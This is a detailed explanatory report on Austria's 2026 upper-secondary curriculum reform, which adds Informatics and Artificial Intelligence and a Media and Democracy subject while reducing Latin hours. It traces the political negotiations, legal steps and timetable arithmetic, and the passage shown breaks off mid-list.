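# Austria's plan to add artificial intelligence to the upper secondary curriculum and reduce Latin

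## The January 2026 plan and the schools it concerns

Austria is rewriting the curriculum for the last four years of its academic secondary school, the Allgemeinbildende höhere Schule (AHS), which prepares pupils for university. The reform adds artificial intelligence to the name and content of a compulsory subject, creates a new compulsory subject on media and democracy, and cuts Latin lessons to provide part of the time for both. The first pupils are due to start the new curriculum in September 2027.

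The public argument began in late January 2026, when Austrian media reported the education ministry's plan. The minister, Christoph Wiederkehr of the small liberal party NEOS, confirmed the reports on 29 January. The plan would cut Latin in the upper level by a third, from 12 to 8 weekly hours over four years, according to Brussels Signal's *Austria to cut Latin lessons in favour of teaching AI and ‘democracy’*. Informatics would gain an hour and become "Informatics and Artificial Intelligence", and schools would also teach a new subject called "Media and Democracy". Wiederkehr told the state broadcaster ORF that he cared about Latin but that "other topics have become more important in the last decades".

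Those figures have changed since parliament created the two subjects by law in July 2026. News.at's *Neue AHS-Lehrpläne in Begutachtung* (2026) reported that the draft curriculum that followed takes two weekly hours from Latin or the second modern language, whereas the January plan took four from Latin. The draft also lets schools find the time elsewhere. In October the largest opposition party, FPÖ (2026), was still complaining that schools had no finished curricula.

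### Counting in weekly hours

Austrian curricula measure a subject in weekly hours (Wochenstunden), added up over the four upper-level years. One weekly hour is one lesson a week for one school year, so twelve weekly hours of Latin are three lessons a week for four years, and eight are two lessons a week. With about 35 teaching weeks in a year, the January plan would have removed roughly 140 of a pupil's 420 Latin lessons.

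Weekly hours can be counted per year or added up across the whole upper level, and press reports have mixed the two. *Kürzung von Fremdsprachenstunden in der AHS-Oberstufe und deren Auswirkungen auf das Maturaniveau*, a parliamentary question of May 2026 from Brückl, the FPÖ's education spokesman, quotes a newspaper article in which Informatics rises from two weekly hours to three and Latin falls from three to two. The Informatics figures are totals for the whole upper level, while the Latin figures are lessons per week in every year. Counted as totals, Informatics gained one hour and Latin lost four.

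Media and Democracy accounts for two of the other three, if its size in January was the same as in the spring reports. Schools would decide how to use the last one, according to the January reports summarized in Particle.news' *Austria Reportedly Plans AI and Media Literacy Classes as Latin Is Reduced*. The summary also includes a smaller Latin cut at the Realgymnasium, the science-oriented type of AHS, and a warning that key details were unconfirmed.

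The January plan cut Latin severely but added only a modest amount of AI. Pupils at a Gymnasium, the language-oriented type of AHS, would have had eight weekly hours of Latin and three of Informatics, and AI is only one part of Informatics. Brussels Signal nevertheless opened its story by predicting that Austrian pupils would soon study ChatGPT more than Cicero. Wiederkehr did not propose to abolish Latin, but enough people believed he had that his party's Upper Austrian branch, NEOS OÖ, published a denial in February, *Weniger Mythen, mehr Zukunft* (2026).

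The first reactions were divided. Beate Meinl-Reisinger, the foreign minister and NEOS leader, wrote that she had enjoyed Latin at school but that it was high time to arrive in the 21st century. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, welcomed Media and Democracy as a help to young people online. Herbert Weiss of the secondary school teachers' union called the plan an attack on schools and thought it wrong to cut language teaching in a globalised world. Brückl argued that Latin trains the systematic thinking needed for programming and the critical use of AI, so cutting it to make room for AI defeats the purpose.

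According to Brussels Signal, Nina Aringer, a philologist at the University of Vienna, liked the new content but would have spread it across all existing subjects, because a new subject had neither a curriculum nor trained teachers. Her objection was to the method and timing, and it did not depend on the value of Latin.

### The AHS and its pupils

Children enter the AHS at about ten, after four years of primary school, and stay for up to eight years. Austrians number the classes from the point of entry, so the "fifth class" is the ninth year of school, when pupils are 14 or 15. Classes 1 to 4 form the lower level and classes 5 to 8 the upper level. According to the European education network Eurydice, the lower level has had new curricula since 2023/24. The upper-level draft of 2026 builds on them.

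Many pupils leave after class 4 for a vocational school. Others enter then from the Mittelschule, the general lower secondary school, often to attend an Oberstufenrealgymnasium, which has only the upper four classes. The upper level is still smaller than the lower, with 91,696 pupils compared with 125,375 in 2024/25, according to Statistik Austria (2025), the national statistics office.

The office counts pupils by type of school, so the share of an age group in the AHS upper level can only be estimated. The upper level had 91,696 pupils across four grades, or about 22,900 per grade. The Mittelschule and the AHS lower level together had 344,560 pupils across four grades, or about 86,000 per grade. On these figures, somewhat more than a quarter of each age group is in the AHS upper level. Repeated years and differences in size between birth years make the estimate less exact, but probably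 not by enough to change the conclusion that the reform concerns a minority of Austrian teenagers.

Statistik Austria (2026) found that 63.5 percent of pupils who enter the upper level complete it in the regular time, and 7.9 percent change school type or drop out after the first year. In the province of Styria, Landesstatistik Steiermark's *Schülerinnen und Schüler an allgemeinbildenden höheren Schulen* lists, for 2024/25, 3,737 pupils in class 5 and 3,183 in class 8.

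There is no single AHS curriculum for the upper level. Each type has its own:

- The Gymnasium puts the weight on languages. Its pupils normally take Latin as well as English and a further language, which may be ancient Greek.
- The Realgymnasium has more mathematics and science, and its pupils choose between Latin and a second modern language.
- The Wirtschaftskundliches Realgymnasium leans towards economics and everyday life, with the same choice between Latin and a modern language.

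News.at notes that a few schools, such as the Theresianum in Vienna, even have their own curriculum. General statements about the future of Latin in the AHS are therefore usually wrong for some schools. The twelve hours in the January reports apply to the Gymnasium and come from the default timetable, which the ministry sets for schools that have not adopted their own.

All types end in the Matura, the examination that qualifies pupils for university. It consists of written and oral examinations and a final paper on a topic of the pupil's choice. Eurydice reports that since a change in the law in 2024, the paper may be creative or artistic as well as academic, and pupils may replace it with one more examination. The National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed new rules in autumn 2026 that keep that choice, according to Heute's *Matura wird einfacher* (2026). At the AHS, 93.7 percent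 of candidates passed in the main session of 2025, according to Statistik Austria (2026). Latin and the second modern language can both be Matura subjects, which is one reason teachers watch their hours so closely.

Vocational colleges (berufsbildende höhere Schulen) also award a Matura, after a five-year course that pupils enter at the same age as the AHS upper level. A parliamentary answer on the Austrian Parliament's website lists both certificates under general university entrance. The vocational colleges are the larger route, with 140,458 pupils in 2024/25. They follow separate curricula, and the AHS reform does not apply to them. For example, the commercial academies (Handelsakademien), which teach business alongside general subjects, have their own 2026 draft curriculum. Any AI lessons in these colleges will not replace Latin lessons.

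### Informatics and Latin before the reform

Since 2022, AHS pupils have had a compulsory subject at the lower level called Digitale Grundbildung (basic digital education), with at least one lesson a week. It covers the use of devices and software, some programming, and how digital media work. In the debate of 16 July 2026, a member of the Federal Council, the upper house, said that Informatics and Artificial Intelligence would follow directly on from Digitale Grundbildung (Parlament Österreich, 2026, transcript).

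After class 4, informatics was compulsory for only two weekly hours in the entire upper level, normally both in class 5. Pupils could then drop it at 15 or continue it as an elective. Wiederkehr (2026) told the National Council in July that the requirement was two hours over the whole upper level, "not two weekly hours in each year". He described the additional hour as an increase of 50 percent. That is correct, but the starting point was low, and three weekly hours spread over four years still average less than one lesson a week.

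Under the default timetable, a Gymnasium pupil had six times as much Latin as Informatics in the upper level. Gymnasium pupils can start Latin in class 3 and study it for six years, or take a modern language in class 3 and start Latin in class 5, studying it for four years. At the Realgymnasium and the Wirtschaftskundliches Realgymnasium, pupils who choose Latin over a second modern language also normally start in class 5.

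The Vienna school authority, Bildungsdirektion Wien, runs a four-year Latin course across schools for pupils whose own schools do not offer the subject. It begins in class 5 and totals 10 weekly hours. The authority treats the course as support for gifted pupils and recommends it only to those prepared to take tests and receive marks for all four years. These pupils can then take Latin at the Matura, written or oral, and they meet the Latin requirement that some university degrees still have. The January plan would have given Gymnasium pupils who began Latin in class 5 eight weekly hours, two fewer than this course.

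It is hard to say how many pupils learn Latin, because the general school statistics do not count pupils by subject. Ruf, a Federal Council member for the conservative ÖVP, said that only 5 percent learn it, but did not say 5 percent of whom. If he meant all 1,185,525 pupils in Austrian schools, the number would be about 59,000, which is plausible for a subject taught from class 3 to class 8 in one branch of the system. Five percent of the AHS upper level would be fewer than 4,600 pupils, which is hardly possible when Latin is a normal part of the Gymnasium. The first reading is much more likely, but the figure is still only a claim made in a debate.

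Ruf defended Latin, asking why it of all subjects should make room for AI if so few pupils take it. He asked whether vocational schools would now cut cooking because of the Thermomix, a kitchen machine that does much of the work, or bookkeeping because software does it. Cutting Latin frees hours only for the pupils who take it, so those who take a second modern language instead need to find the time elsewhere. By spring, the ministry's plan included a cut of two hours to the second modern language for these pupils, and more than 320 academics and language teachers had signed an open letter against it, according to the article that Brückl quoted.

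### The parties

Ruf's party governs together with Wiederkehr's. Austria has had a three-party coalition since March 2025:

- The ÖVP, the conservative People's Party, is the largest of the three and has traditionally been protective of the Gymnasium.
- The SPÖ, the Social Democrats, welcomed the reform through its education spokesman, Heinrich Himmer, whom Pressefeuer quotes on "skills for the future".
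- NEOS, liberal and much the smallest partner, holds the education ministry and made the plan its own.

The opposition parties are the FPÖ, the right-wing Freedom Party, which won the most votes in the 2024 election, and the Greens, who governed with the ÖVP until 2025. When the reform came to a vote in July, the FPÖ's Brückl attacked the possible Latin cut as state-ordered levelling down, while the Greens' Sigrid Maurer said clear rules were missing, according to News.at's *Zwei neue Gegenstände in den Schulen* (2026).

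The coalition partners had agreed on the general direction before January. A speaker from the governing parties reminded the National Council on 25 February 2026 that they had promised new curricula and a place for AI in schools in their government programme, and added that pupils also needed a good general and language education (Parlament Österreich, 2026). Another speaker that morning, defending Wiederkehr, compared the curriculum to a glass that ministers keep filling and nobody drinks from. When this speaker said the reform would weaken no subject, someone on the ÖVP benches called out, "Oh yes, it does!" (Parlament Österreich, 2026).

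## From announcement to law

Adding a compulsory subject in Austria's academic secondary schools takes two legal steps. Parliament first amends the School Organisation Act (Schulorganisationsgesetz), which lists the compulsory subjects for each kind of school. The education minister then issues a decree that sets the hours, classes and content. Parliament completed the first step in July 2026. The decree was still a draft when the press last reported on it, in October.

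### What the law fixes

Section 39 of the Act lists the subjects for the AHS. The pre-reform wording, reproduced on the legal information site JUSLINE, makes Latin compulsory at the Gymnasium but gives no hours for any subject. It calls informatics "Media and Informatics", so the statute already had a subject with "media" in its title before the proposal for Media and Democracy.

Because the list contains no hours, Wiederkehr could shorten Latin by decree. He would have needed a vote in parliament only to remove the subject from the Gymnasium altogether. He did need a law to add the new subjects, at least those that every AHS must offer. A subject for a single type of school seems not to need one, since the list ends with a clause allowing whatever else a type needs for its particular profile. For example, the draft decree gives the Wirtschaftskundliches Realgymnasium a new compulsory subject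 on business, innovation and sustainability, which the July law did not have to mention.

Under this division of powers, a NEOS minister could sign a decree alone, but the party needed the ÖVP's votes to pass a law. The ÖVP could therefore make its support for the new subjects depend on what the decree would do to Latin. A later minister could reverse the new hours by decree, but would need a majority in parliament to delete the subjects.

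### The February debate

On 25 February 2026 the National Council debated school reform for an hour. The debate's official title, recorded in the Nationalrat's *Zukunftsfittes Bildungssystem*, referred to "courageous reform steps" and to bringing curricula into the 21st century, much as Meinl-Reisinger had in January. Yannick Shetty, who leads the NEOS deputies, spoke first.

The fullest defence of the Latin cut came from Martina von Künsberg Sarre, the party's education spokeswoman, who also made the comparison with the overfilled glass. Künsberg Sarre (2026) argued that Latin had once been compulsory and a condition for university study, and that schools had already reduced it in the 1970s and 1980s in favour of other languages and the sciences. She said nobody now thought that decision wrong or wanted compulsory ancient Greek back.

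She then named her allies. The Wirtschaftsbund, a business association, had been asking for more informatics for years, and the Schülerunion, a pupils' organisation, wanted democracy as a subject. Karlheinz Töchterle, a Latinist and former science minister, had remarked that Latin would not save the West. All three belong to the ÖVP or are close to it, so she was probably addressing her coalition partner more than the opposition. She also mentioned a ministry survey with over 40,000 participants, a large share of whom wanted reform. The survey is weak support for this particular reform, because a parent who wants schools to change may still want twelve hours of Latin.

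Nico Marchetti, general secretary of the coalition partner ÖVP, responded by recalling the promises in the government programme. Marchetti (2026) said that his party fully supported the Gymnasium, which nobody should weaken or abolish, and that new technology had made language education more important. He said the coalition would review the curricula of the AHS and the commercial schools and negotiate over them together, and that teachers, pupils and parents should also be involved.

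Marchetti did not reject the plan, but he did not accept the cut from twelve hours to eight or say what cut he would accept. He played the subject down, saying that only 4 percent of pupils learn Latin (his party colleague Ruf has put it at 5 percent) and that no decision about it would solve the schools' other problems, such as the number of Viennese children who start school without German. He also said he would rather argue with NEOS about the better curriculum than with the FPÖ about leaving the European Union. So the ÖVP wanted a different deal but did not want to break up the coalition over it.

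### The spring compromise

In spring, the government presented a deal on the curriculum reform at a Friday press conference that was mainly about a ban on social media for children under 14, according to The International's *Austria Agrees on Social Media Ban for Under-14s*. Latin would lose two of its twelve weekly hours instead of four.

All three coalition parties had something to present. Vice Chancellor Andreas Babler of the SPÖ explained the ban and said the measures accompanying it would include better media education. Alexander Pröll, the ÖVP's state secretary for digital affairs, promised a draft law on age checks by the end of June. Wiederkehr got his new subjects and called the result "a good compromise because it will work well in practice".

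However, almost none of the children covered by the ban would take the new subject, Media and Democracy, because pupils enter the upper level at 14 or 15, when they are just old enough to open an account. The government promised other kinds of school only updated teaching materials and teacher training. The subject may well help the teenagers who take it, but it does little to prepare younger children.

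The agreement on the curriculum was also not quite complete that Friday. The ministry had settled it with the representatives of teachers, pupils and parents, known in Austria as the school partners. The International reported that the coalition parties still had to adopt it formally.

In addition to halving the Latin cut, the compromise let schools that set their own timetables take the hours from other subjects or teach the new content within existing subjects. Wiederkehr agreed to this after protests from the teachers' union, politicians and well-known people in culture and science, according to News.at's *Bücher und Lehrerfortbildung für neue AHS-Fächer in Arbeit* (2026). About nine in ten AHS set their own timetables.

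News.at also observed that opponents had objected less to lessons on AI and media than to the hours that would be cut to make room for them. That fits the settlement, in which Wiederkehr kept both new subjects at the size he wanted and gave way on where the time would come from. The ÖVP could tell its voters that no Gymnasium with its own timetable had to cut Latin.

### A bill about adult certificates

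The changes to the two subjects reached parliament in June, in government bill 524. Most of the bill amends the rules for an examination unrelated to the AHS, which lets adults, and young people from the age of 16, obtain the compulsory-school certificate they missed. This examination takes up more than half of the twelve pages of the Austrian parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, which prints the old and new wording side by side. Candidates will have to show basic digital skills, for instance, and in return will choose one optional area instead of two. The bill also moved the start of the headscarf ban for girls up to 14, so that it would not take effect in the middle of summer school.

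The ministry's impact assessment, *Novelle des Pflichtschulabschluss-Prüfungs-Gesetzes* (Bundesministerium für Bildung, 2026), suggests that officials added the AHS subjects late. It lists 2025 as its year of creation, before the January announcement, and 9 June 2026 as its last update. The bill's goals and measures include the new subjects, but the section on the problem the bill is meant to solve covers only the certificate and gives no reason why AHS pupils need either subject.

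Austrian ministries normally publish a draft law for comment (Begutachtung) before the government sends it to parliament. Because the new subjects were added late, the ministry had done this only for the examination rules. When the education committee met on 17 June, Sigrid Maurer of the Greens and Christoph Steiner of the FPÖ objected to the omission, according to APA-OTS's *Bildungsausschuss* (2026). Maurer said she welcomed the changes to the examination but could not support the rest.

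In committee, Katayun Pracher-Hilander of the FPÖ asked who would decide "what is good and what is evil" for Media and Democracy. Wiederkehr replied that curricula must always be ideologically neutral, and that the content would be set out in decrees, which the ministry would publish for comment. He described the change to Latin as a "gentle reduction". Marchetti agreed that it was gentle, because schools could keep their present hours if they wished. The coalition parties then voted the bill through.

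### The impact assessment and the extra hour

In the bill's impact assessment, which is meant to inform parliament of the bill's costs and effects, the Bundesministerium für Bildung reported no additional cost. It said that Media and Democracy would fit into the curricula without raising the total number of weekly hours, and that the development of Informatics into Informatics and Artificial Intelligence would be "qualitative", not quantitative.

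That last statement does not match the rest of the ministry's plans. Wiederkehr had presented an additional hour of Informatics at the spring press conference, before the final version of the assessment. He announced it again to deputies on 7 July (Nationalrat, 2026), and a week later it was in the draft decree.

The statement is defensible on a narrow reading, because the assessment covers the law, which only changes the subject's name, while the extra hour comes from the decree. Someone may also have copied the sentence from an earlier version of the plan, and nobody corrected it. Either way, a deputy who relied on the assessment would have concluded that Informatics was staying at two hours.

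The claim about costs is better supported. If a school replaces two hours of Latin and one elective hour with three hours of the new content, each class has as many hours as before, and the state pays for about as many lessons. But the estimate leaves out preparation, which costs money even if the ministry pays for it from an existing budget. In August the ministry was planning additional teaching materials and a part-time course for teachers of Media and Democracy at five university colleges of teacher education.

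### The July votes and the Greens' objection

The National Council passed the bill on 7 July with the votes of the coalition. Marchetti called it "a very good compromise" because he valued the new subjects and was glad that schools would not automatically cut the second foreign language. In February, Wiederkehr's party had argued for less Latin as part of a modern general education. By July he was saying that schools would have more freedom than before and could even expand Latin or ancient Greek, News.at reported.

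The Greens approved of the two subjects but voted against the law. Maurer objected that it did not set the subjects' hours or content, or specify which classes would have them. She called it a "PR show" and said the government was taking the second step before the first.

This is correct as a description of the law. Wiederkehr had announced the hours in spring, but the law does not bind him or a successor to them. In early July, the public had still seen no curriculum for either subject.

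The government answered that laws are not meant to contain such things. Marchetti had told the committee in June that curricula belong in decrees and that the bill was a technical change. Stark (2026), an ÖVP member of the Federal Council, repeated the point on 16 July. He said that Parliament seldom passes curricula as laws, and that it was not very unusual for it to set the framework and leave the rest to decrees.

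He was right about Austrian practice. Section 39 gives no hours for mathematics either, and nobody complains that this leaves the subject undefined. But members know roughly what schools teach in an old subject, while for a new one they have only the title unless the ministry shows them a draft. The ministry could have done that before the vote without putting any hours into the law.

It might not have taken much longer. Work on the other subjects was well advanced by then. Gwb.schule.at's *Geografie und wirtschaftliche Bildung* (2026) shows that the geography curriculum had reached its fourth draft on 17 April. The two new subjects may have been further behind, but the ministry published the whole package on 14 July, only a week after the National Council had voted.

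The draft came out two days before the bill reached the Federal Council. Irene Partl of the FPÖ opened the debate there on the evening of 16 July by repeating the earlier complaint that members did not know the school years, the hours, the content or the cuts. She said the government was asking them to buy a package that it had not finished packing (Bundesrat, 2026). Much of her criticism was already out of date, because anyone could look up the answers in the draft.

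Members had learned in committee on 14 July that the draft was out for comment. Simone Jagl of the Greens was glad that people could now read it, but she objected to the timing. She argued that a consultation that starts after the National Council has passed the law is no real consultation on the package as a whole. She also complained that the government had put the AHS subjects into the bill at very short notice, without properly involving teachers, parents or pupils. Her argument about timing is better than Partl's, and Stark's answer does not address it, because one can accept that details belong in a decree and still want to read the decree before voting on the law.

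Julia Deutsch of NEOS came closest to a direct reply. According to the Bundesrat transcript, she said she understood the criticism that everything was going very fast, but that it had to. Schools need a year to prepare for a new curriculum and train their teachers, so the government had to act that summer for a start in September 2027.

Her reasoning is sound, but it applies at least as much to the decree as to the law, because teachers cannot prepare lessons from a subject's name alone. If schools need a full year to prepare, they needed the final curriculum by September 2026, and they did not have it by then.

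A majority of the Federal Council's education committee had recommended that the chamber raise no objection. An objection would only have delayed the law, because the National Council can override one by voting again.

### The state of the decree

The public could comment on the draft decree until 11 August. That gave teachers and parents four weeks, all in the summer holidays, to respond to a text that rewrites the curriculum for the whole upper level, not only for the two subjects in the news. The Kinder- und Jugendanwaltschaften, the public offices that represent children's rights in the Austrian provinces, were among those who replied, and they included comments from the Vienna office's youth advisory board.

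The ministry had not issued the final decree by mid-October, leaving only the summer draft. "We still have no curriculum on the table," Georg Stockinger, who chairs the AHS teachers' union, complained in News.at's *Oberstufen-Lehrpläne für Lehrer nicht mehr seriös umsetzbar* (16 October 2026). Each school has to decide by February 2027 whether to teach Media and Democracy as a separate subject or within others such as history. Stockinger said that at some schools the committee of teachers, parents and pupils had already voted on this without knowing what the final curriculum would contain.

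The FPÖ made the same complaint that morning. In the party's *Der Lehrplanreform ist ein ‚Nichtgenügend‘ auszustellen!* (2026), Brückl gave the reform the worst mark in the Austrian school system and said schools had too little time to prepare. He was probably reacting to Stockinger's interview, so his statement adds little evidence. Stockinger is not neutral either, since his union had opposed the reform from the start. But whether a decree exists is easy to check, and he would have gained little by getting it wrong.

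A decree takes effect only once the government has published it in the Federal Law Gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt). No news of the curriculum decree's publication had appeared by 6 December 2026. The ministry was probably still working on it, because the union and the largest opposition party were both waiting for the text and its publication would probably have made the news. However, a decree can enter the gazette without a press conference.

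It is therefore not known whether the ministry changed anything in response to the comments. The hours and content now under discussion come from the July draft, and Wiederkehr can still change them without going back to parliament.

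## How the hours are rearranged, and why many schools need not cut Latin

The July draft automatically cuts Latin only at schools that use the default timetable, about ten percent of schools according to News.at. The others can keep all their Latin if they find room for the new subjects elsewhere.

### Default and school-set timetables

The default timetable (subsidiäre Stundentafel) is a complete table of subjects, classes and weekly hours, and each type of AHS has its own.

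A school that sets its own timetable (autonome Stundentafel) must give each subject a minimum number of hours. These minimums add up to less than the total pupils must attend, and the school can use the remaining hours to lengthen existing subjects or create a new one.

The school community committee (Schulgemeinschaftsausschuss, SGA), where teachers, parents and pupils vote, makes the decision. Its decisions can last for years. Franziskanergymnasium Hall's *Stundentafel* (2024), the timetable of a Franciscan school in Tyrol, still cites a vote from January 2014. It gives Latin three lessons a week in every upper-level year, 12 weekly hours in all. Stift Kremsmünster's *Stundentafel Unterstufe & Oberstufe*, the timetable of an abbey school in Upper Austria, also lists 12 hours of Latin, along with 13 of French or Greek but only two of informatics, both in class 5.

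Two church schools are not a fair sample. But Hall has set its own hours for years and still teaches twelve hours of Latin, so freedom over the timetable does not by itself lead schools to cut the subject.

If the ten percent of schools that use the default timetable are of average size, they have about 9,000 upper-level pupils. Some of these pupils learn a second modern language instead of Latin, so fewer would automatically lose Latin lessons.

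The default could apply to more schools than that. A timetable from 2014 has no hours for Media and Democracy, so every committee has to vote again before the new curriculum starts. If teachers, parents and pupils cannot agree on which subject should lose hours, the school would presumably use the ministry's default timetable, which includes the shorter Latin course.

### The sums in January and July

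Both versions of the reform leave the total number of weekly hours unchanged, so every hour for a new subject must come from an existing one. The table shows the changes for a Gymnasium pupil under the default timetable. The lesson counts assume 35 teaching weeks a year, which is slightly too many for class 8, where lessons stop early for the Matura.

| | January plan, weekly hours | January plan, lessons | July draft, weekly hours | July draft, lessons |
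|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin (in July: or second modern language) | −4 | −140 | −2 | −70 |
| Elective hours | 0 | 0 | −1 | −35 |
| Informatics and Artificial Intelligence | +1 | +35 | +1 | +35 |
| Media and Democracy | +2 | +70 | +2 | +70 |
| Hour for the school to assign | +1 | +35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The compromise returned two hours to Latin. One came from the hour that schools would have been free to assign, and the other from the electives. Pupils will therefore choose slightly less of their own timetable. The draft also adds four electives, including project management and a course on careers and life planning.

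Pupils who start Latin earlier lose a smaller share of their course. A pupil who begins in class 5 goes from 12 weekly hours to 10, a loss of one sixth. Pupils who begin in class 3 have already had seven weekly hours at Hall, or eight at Kremsmünster, by the time they reach the upper level. With Kremsmünster's hours, the July cut would reduce the six-year course by a tenth, from 20 hours to 18. The January plan would have reduced it by a fifth, to 16. The "third less Latin" in the January headlines was correct for the upper level, but it was correct for the whole course only if pupils started in class 5.

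The figures differ for other types of school, though less than it seemed from the debate. At a Realgymnasium on the default timetable, pupils lose two hours of Latin or French, depending on which group they are in. Before the compromise, Latin at the Gymnasium would have lost twice as many hours as the second modern language.

The Wirtschaftskundliches Realgymnasium also gets a new business subject, which takes its hours from geography unless a school finds them elsewhere. In all school types, chemistry moves from classes 7 and 8 to classes 6 and 7 unless a school decides otherwise.

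### One school and its choices

A hypothetical Gymnasium that sets its own hours teaches 12 weekly hours of Latin, 12 of French, seven of history and two of informatics. It also uses two of its free hours for a theatre course it designed. By September 2027, its committee must make room for two hours of Media and Democracy and a third hour of informatics.

The easiest choice for a school is to adopt the default timetable. This cuts Latin to ten hours and electives by one hour, and teachers don't have to argue about whose subject to cut. But the default is a complete timetable, so the school would also give up anything it had arranged differently, including the theatre course.

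The committee could instead keep its own timetable and take the hours from other subjects, as long as no subject falls below its minimum. Dropping theatre would free two hours and shortening French by one would free the third, leaving Latin at twelve. A school like Kremsmünster, with 13 hours of French or Greek, could cut one of those hours and still teach as much of that language as Latin.

The teachers' union had this kind of choice in mind when it attacked the plan in March. Herbert Weiss, its chairman at the time, wrote in the magazine of the AHS-Gewerkschaft (2026) that the reform would weaken school autonomy, which the minister claimed it would strengthen. He argued that the new compulsory hours would displace subjects that schools had developed themselves over many years.

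Weiss wrote before the spring compromise, but his calculation is still correct. In the hypothetical school, three hours that the committee could once use as it liked now go to subjects the ministry has chosen. Wiederkehr can correctly reply that schools get more freedom over how they fit everything in, but that does little to help the theatre teacher.

In October the FPÖ complained that the reform sacrifices Latin and the natural sciences to fashionable subjects. The default timetable, as News.at describes it, does not cut physics, chemistry or biology, but a school committee determined to save Latin could take an hour from one of them.

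The school's remaining option is to merge Media and Democracy with an existing subject, most obviously history, which in Austria already includes civic education. The draft makes it easier to combine compulsory subjects, except religion and ethics. The effect on Latin depends on how many hours the merged subject must have. If history with seven hours and Media and Democracy with two become a joint subject with nine, the committee still has to find two hours. If the joint subject needs only seven, no existing subject officially loses hours, but the new content replaces some of the old history lessons. It is unclear from the reports on the draft how many hours will be required, which depends on the final decree.

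Weiss wanted to avoid the exchange by leaving existing subjects alone, teaching media and democracy within them, and adding informatics hours to the present total. He argued that there was money for this because the AHS was still the cheapest type of school in Austria. The added and cut hours balance because the government decided they should. A longer week would also have saved Latin, but it would have cost money and given pupils more lessons.

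### Going below the minimum

Schools can already go below the minimums to some extent, and the draft extends this flexibility. Under the draft, a school may go one weekly hour below the minimum in up to five subjects, according to News.at.

That frees up to five hours, and the new content requires only three. Even a school with every subject at its minimum could therefore introduce both new subjects in full without cutting Latin, by taking one hour from each of three other subjects. It would still have two exceptions left.

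The same rule, presumably meant to help schools set priorities, could also reduce Latin at the schools where it is a low priority. Nothing in the reported version exempts Latin, so such a school could apparently choose it as one of the five and teach an hour less than the minimum. If the minimum is ten, that means nine hours, fewer than the default timetable provides.

### Whether Latin "is not cut"

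The ÖVP has presented the compromise as a rescue. In the National Council on 7 July, Marchetti (2026) said that Latin and the second modern language "are not cut", and explained in the same sentence that schools could still teach both in full under their own timetables. The explanation is accurate, but it does not support the claim, because there is a cut at schools that use the default timetable.

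Marchetti's claim would be easier to defend if he had limited it to schools that set their own timetables, where he has some support from the minister. On 28 July, Wiederkehr answered the nine questions that Brückl had asked in May about the cuts to language teaching, and emphasised that the school-set timetables "remain unchanged" (Bundesministerium für Bildung, 2026). Wiederkehr can only mean the minimum hours for existing subjects, because the timetables that schools use will have to change to make room for Media and Democracy.

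In its answer, the ministry then argues from the minimum hours that standards will not fall. It writes the content of each subject so that a school can teach it within the minimum. For the second modern language, the minimum stays at ten hours and the target level stays at B1 on the Common European Framework of Reference, the scale that European schools use for languages. A B1 speaker can manage most everyday situations. The Matura is designed for the same level. The ministry therefore reasons that ten hours will still be enough, and it expects "no systematic loss of competence".

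This is a good argument about the standard, but a weaker one about what pupils will learn. A pupil with 12 hours of French had about 70 lessons more than the curriculum required, and presumably learned something in them. When the default falls to ten hours, the requirements stay the same but pupils lose those extra lessons. Strong pupils will probably reach B1 anyway, but those who needed the extra lessons may not.

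Brückl had asked whether the ministry had any studies on the link between teaching hours and the level pupils reach. The answer cites none. It refers only to unidentified international data showing that countries can achieve similar or better results with the same or fewer hours if the teaching is good. The ministry may have better evidence from Austrian schools. Some may have been teaching the second modern language for ten hours and others for twelve, and their pupils sit the same standardised written papers. Comparing their results would be imperfect, since schools that choose more language hours probably attract keener pupils, but it would be more informative than a general reference to other countries.

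The ministry was more convincing about a statistic in the open letter begun at the University of Innsbruck to oppose the language cuts. The letter complained that only 7.6 percent of Austrian pupils in school years 5 to 8 learn two or more modern foreign languages, compared with an EU average of 59.9 percent. The ministry replied that the Austrian figure covers all types of school, and that AHS pupils reach the European goal of two foreign languages more often than average. The figure also concerns younger pupils than those the reform affects. It shows that Austria teaches few languages, but it doesn't show that ten hours of French are too few to reach B1.

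All of this concerns modern languages. Brückl asked about foreign languages in general, and the answer gives no separate minimum for Latin. An older version of the Gymnasium curriculum set that minimum at eleven hours, the same as for the second modern language. If eleven still applied, the new default of ten would be lower than the minimum for schools that set their own hours, which would make little sense. Ten is therefore more likely, but the final decree will have to confirm it. If it is ten, the new default equals the fewest hours of Latin a school could previously have chosen without using an exception.

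### Ten hours and the written Matura

Matura candidates write three or four papers. German, mathematics and a modern foreign language are compulsory, and those who write a fourth paper can choose Latin only if they have had at least ten weekly hours of it in the upper level. This ten-hour minimum also appears in JUSLINE's *§ 12 PO Prüfungsgebiete der Klausurprüfung*, which reproduces the examination rules in force since November 2024. It is the same for the six-year and four-year courses, and lessons in classes 3 and 4 do not count towards it.

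The January plan would have given Gymnasium pupils eight hours of Latin. Under these rules, no pupil with only eight hours could have taken the written Latin exam, even after studying the language for six years. The plan would not necessarily have ended the written exam, because the minister sets the examination rules by decree and could have lowered the threshold to eight hours. But the ministry could then no longer have argued that the requirements stay as they are.

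The July draft leaves Latin with ten hours, exactly the minimum for the written paper. A school that used one of its five exceptions to cut Latin to nine hours would gain 35 lessons for something else, but its pupils could no longer choose Latin as a written subject unless they made up the hour in some other way. A school would do better to use the exception on a subject that has no such minimum.

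### Ten hours and the universities

Some Austrian degree programmes require Latin. Under the university entrance decree (Universitätsberechtigungsverordnung), applicants from schools without compulsory Latin must pass an additional Latin examination, usually during their studies. Here too, the threshold is ten weekly hours. Applicants who successfully completed at least that much Latin at a secondary school that leads to the Matura are exempt.

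The authorities enforce the Latin requirement for law students. In *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2020/5/29 Ro 2019/10/0030* (2020), the Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) ruled against a man who had a degree from the Graz University of Technology and enrolled in law at the University of Vienna in 2018. He had challenged the university's decision that he still had to pass Latin. He had neither ten hours of school Latin nor a Matura certificate that met the requirement, and a completed degree in another subject could not replace them.

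Until 2008, pupils had to take all ten hours at the upper level, after the eighth year of school. An amendment in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Änderung der Universitätsberechtigungsverordnung* (2008), dropped that condition, so lessons from the lower level now count too. The official notes to the amendment, published by the education ministry (later known as the BMBWF), describe ten hours as the "absolute minimum" for a qualified education in the language.

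Eight upper-level hours would have affected pupils differently:

- Those who started Latin in class 3 would have been safe. With seven or eight hours from the lower level, they would have reached 15 or 16.
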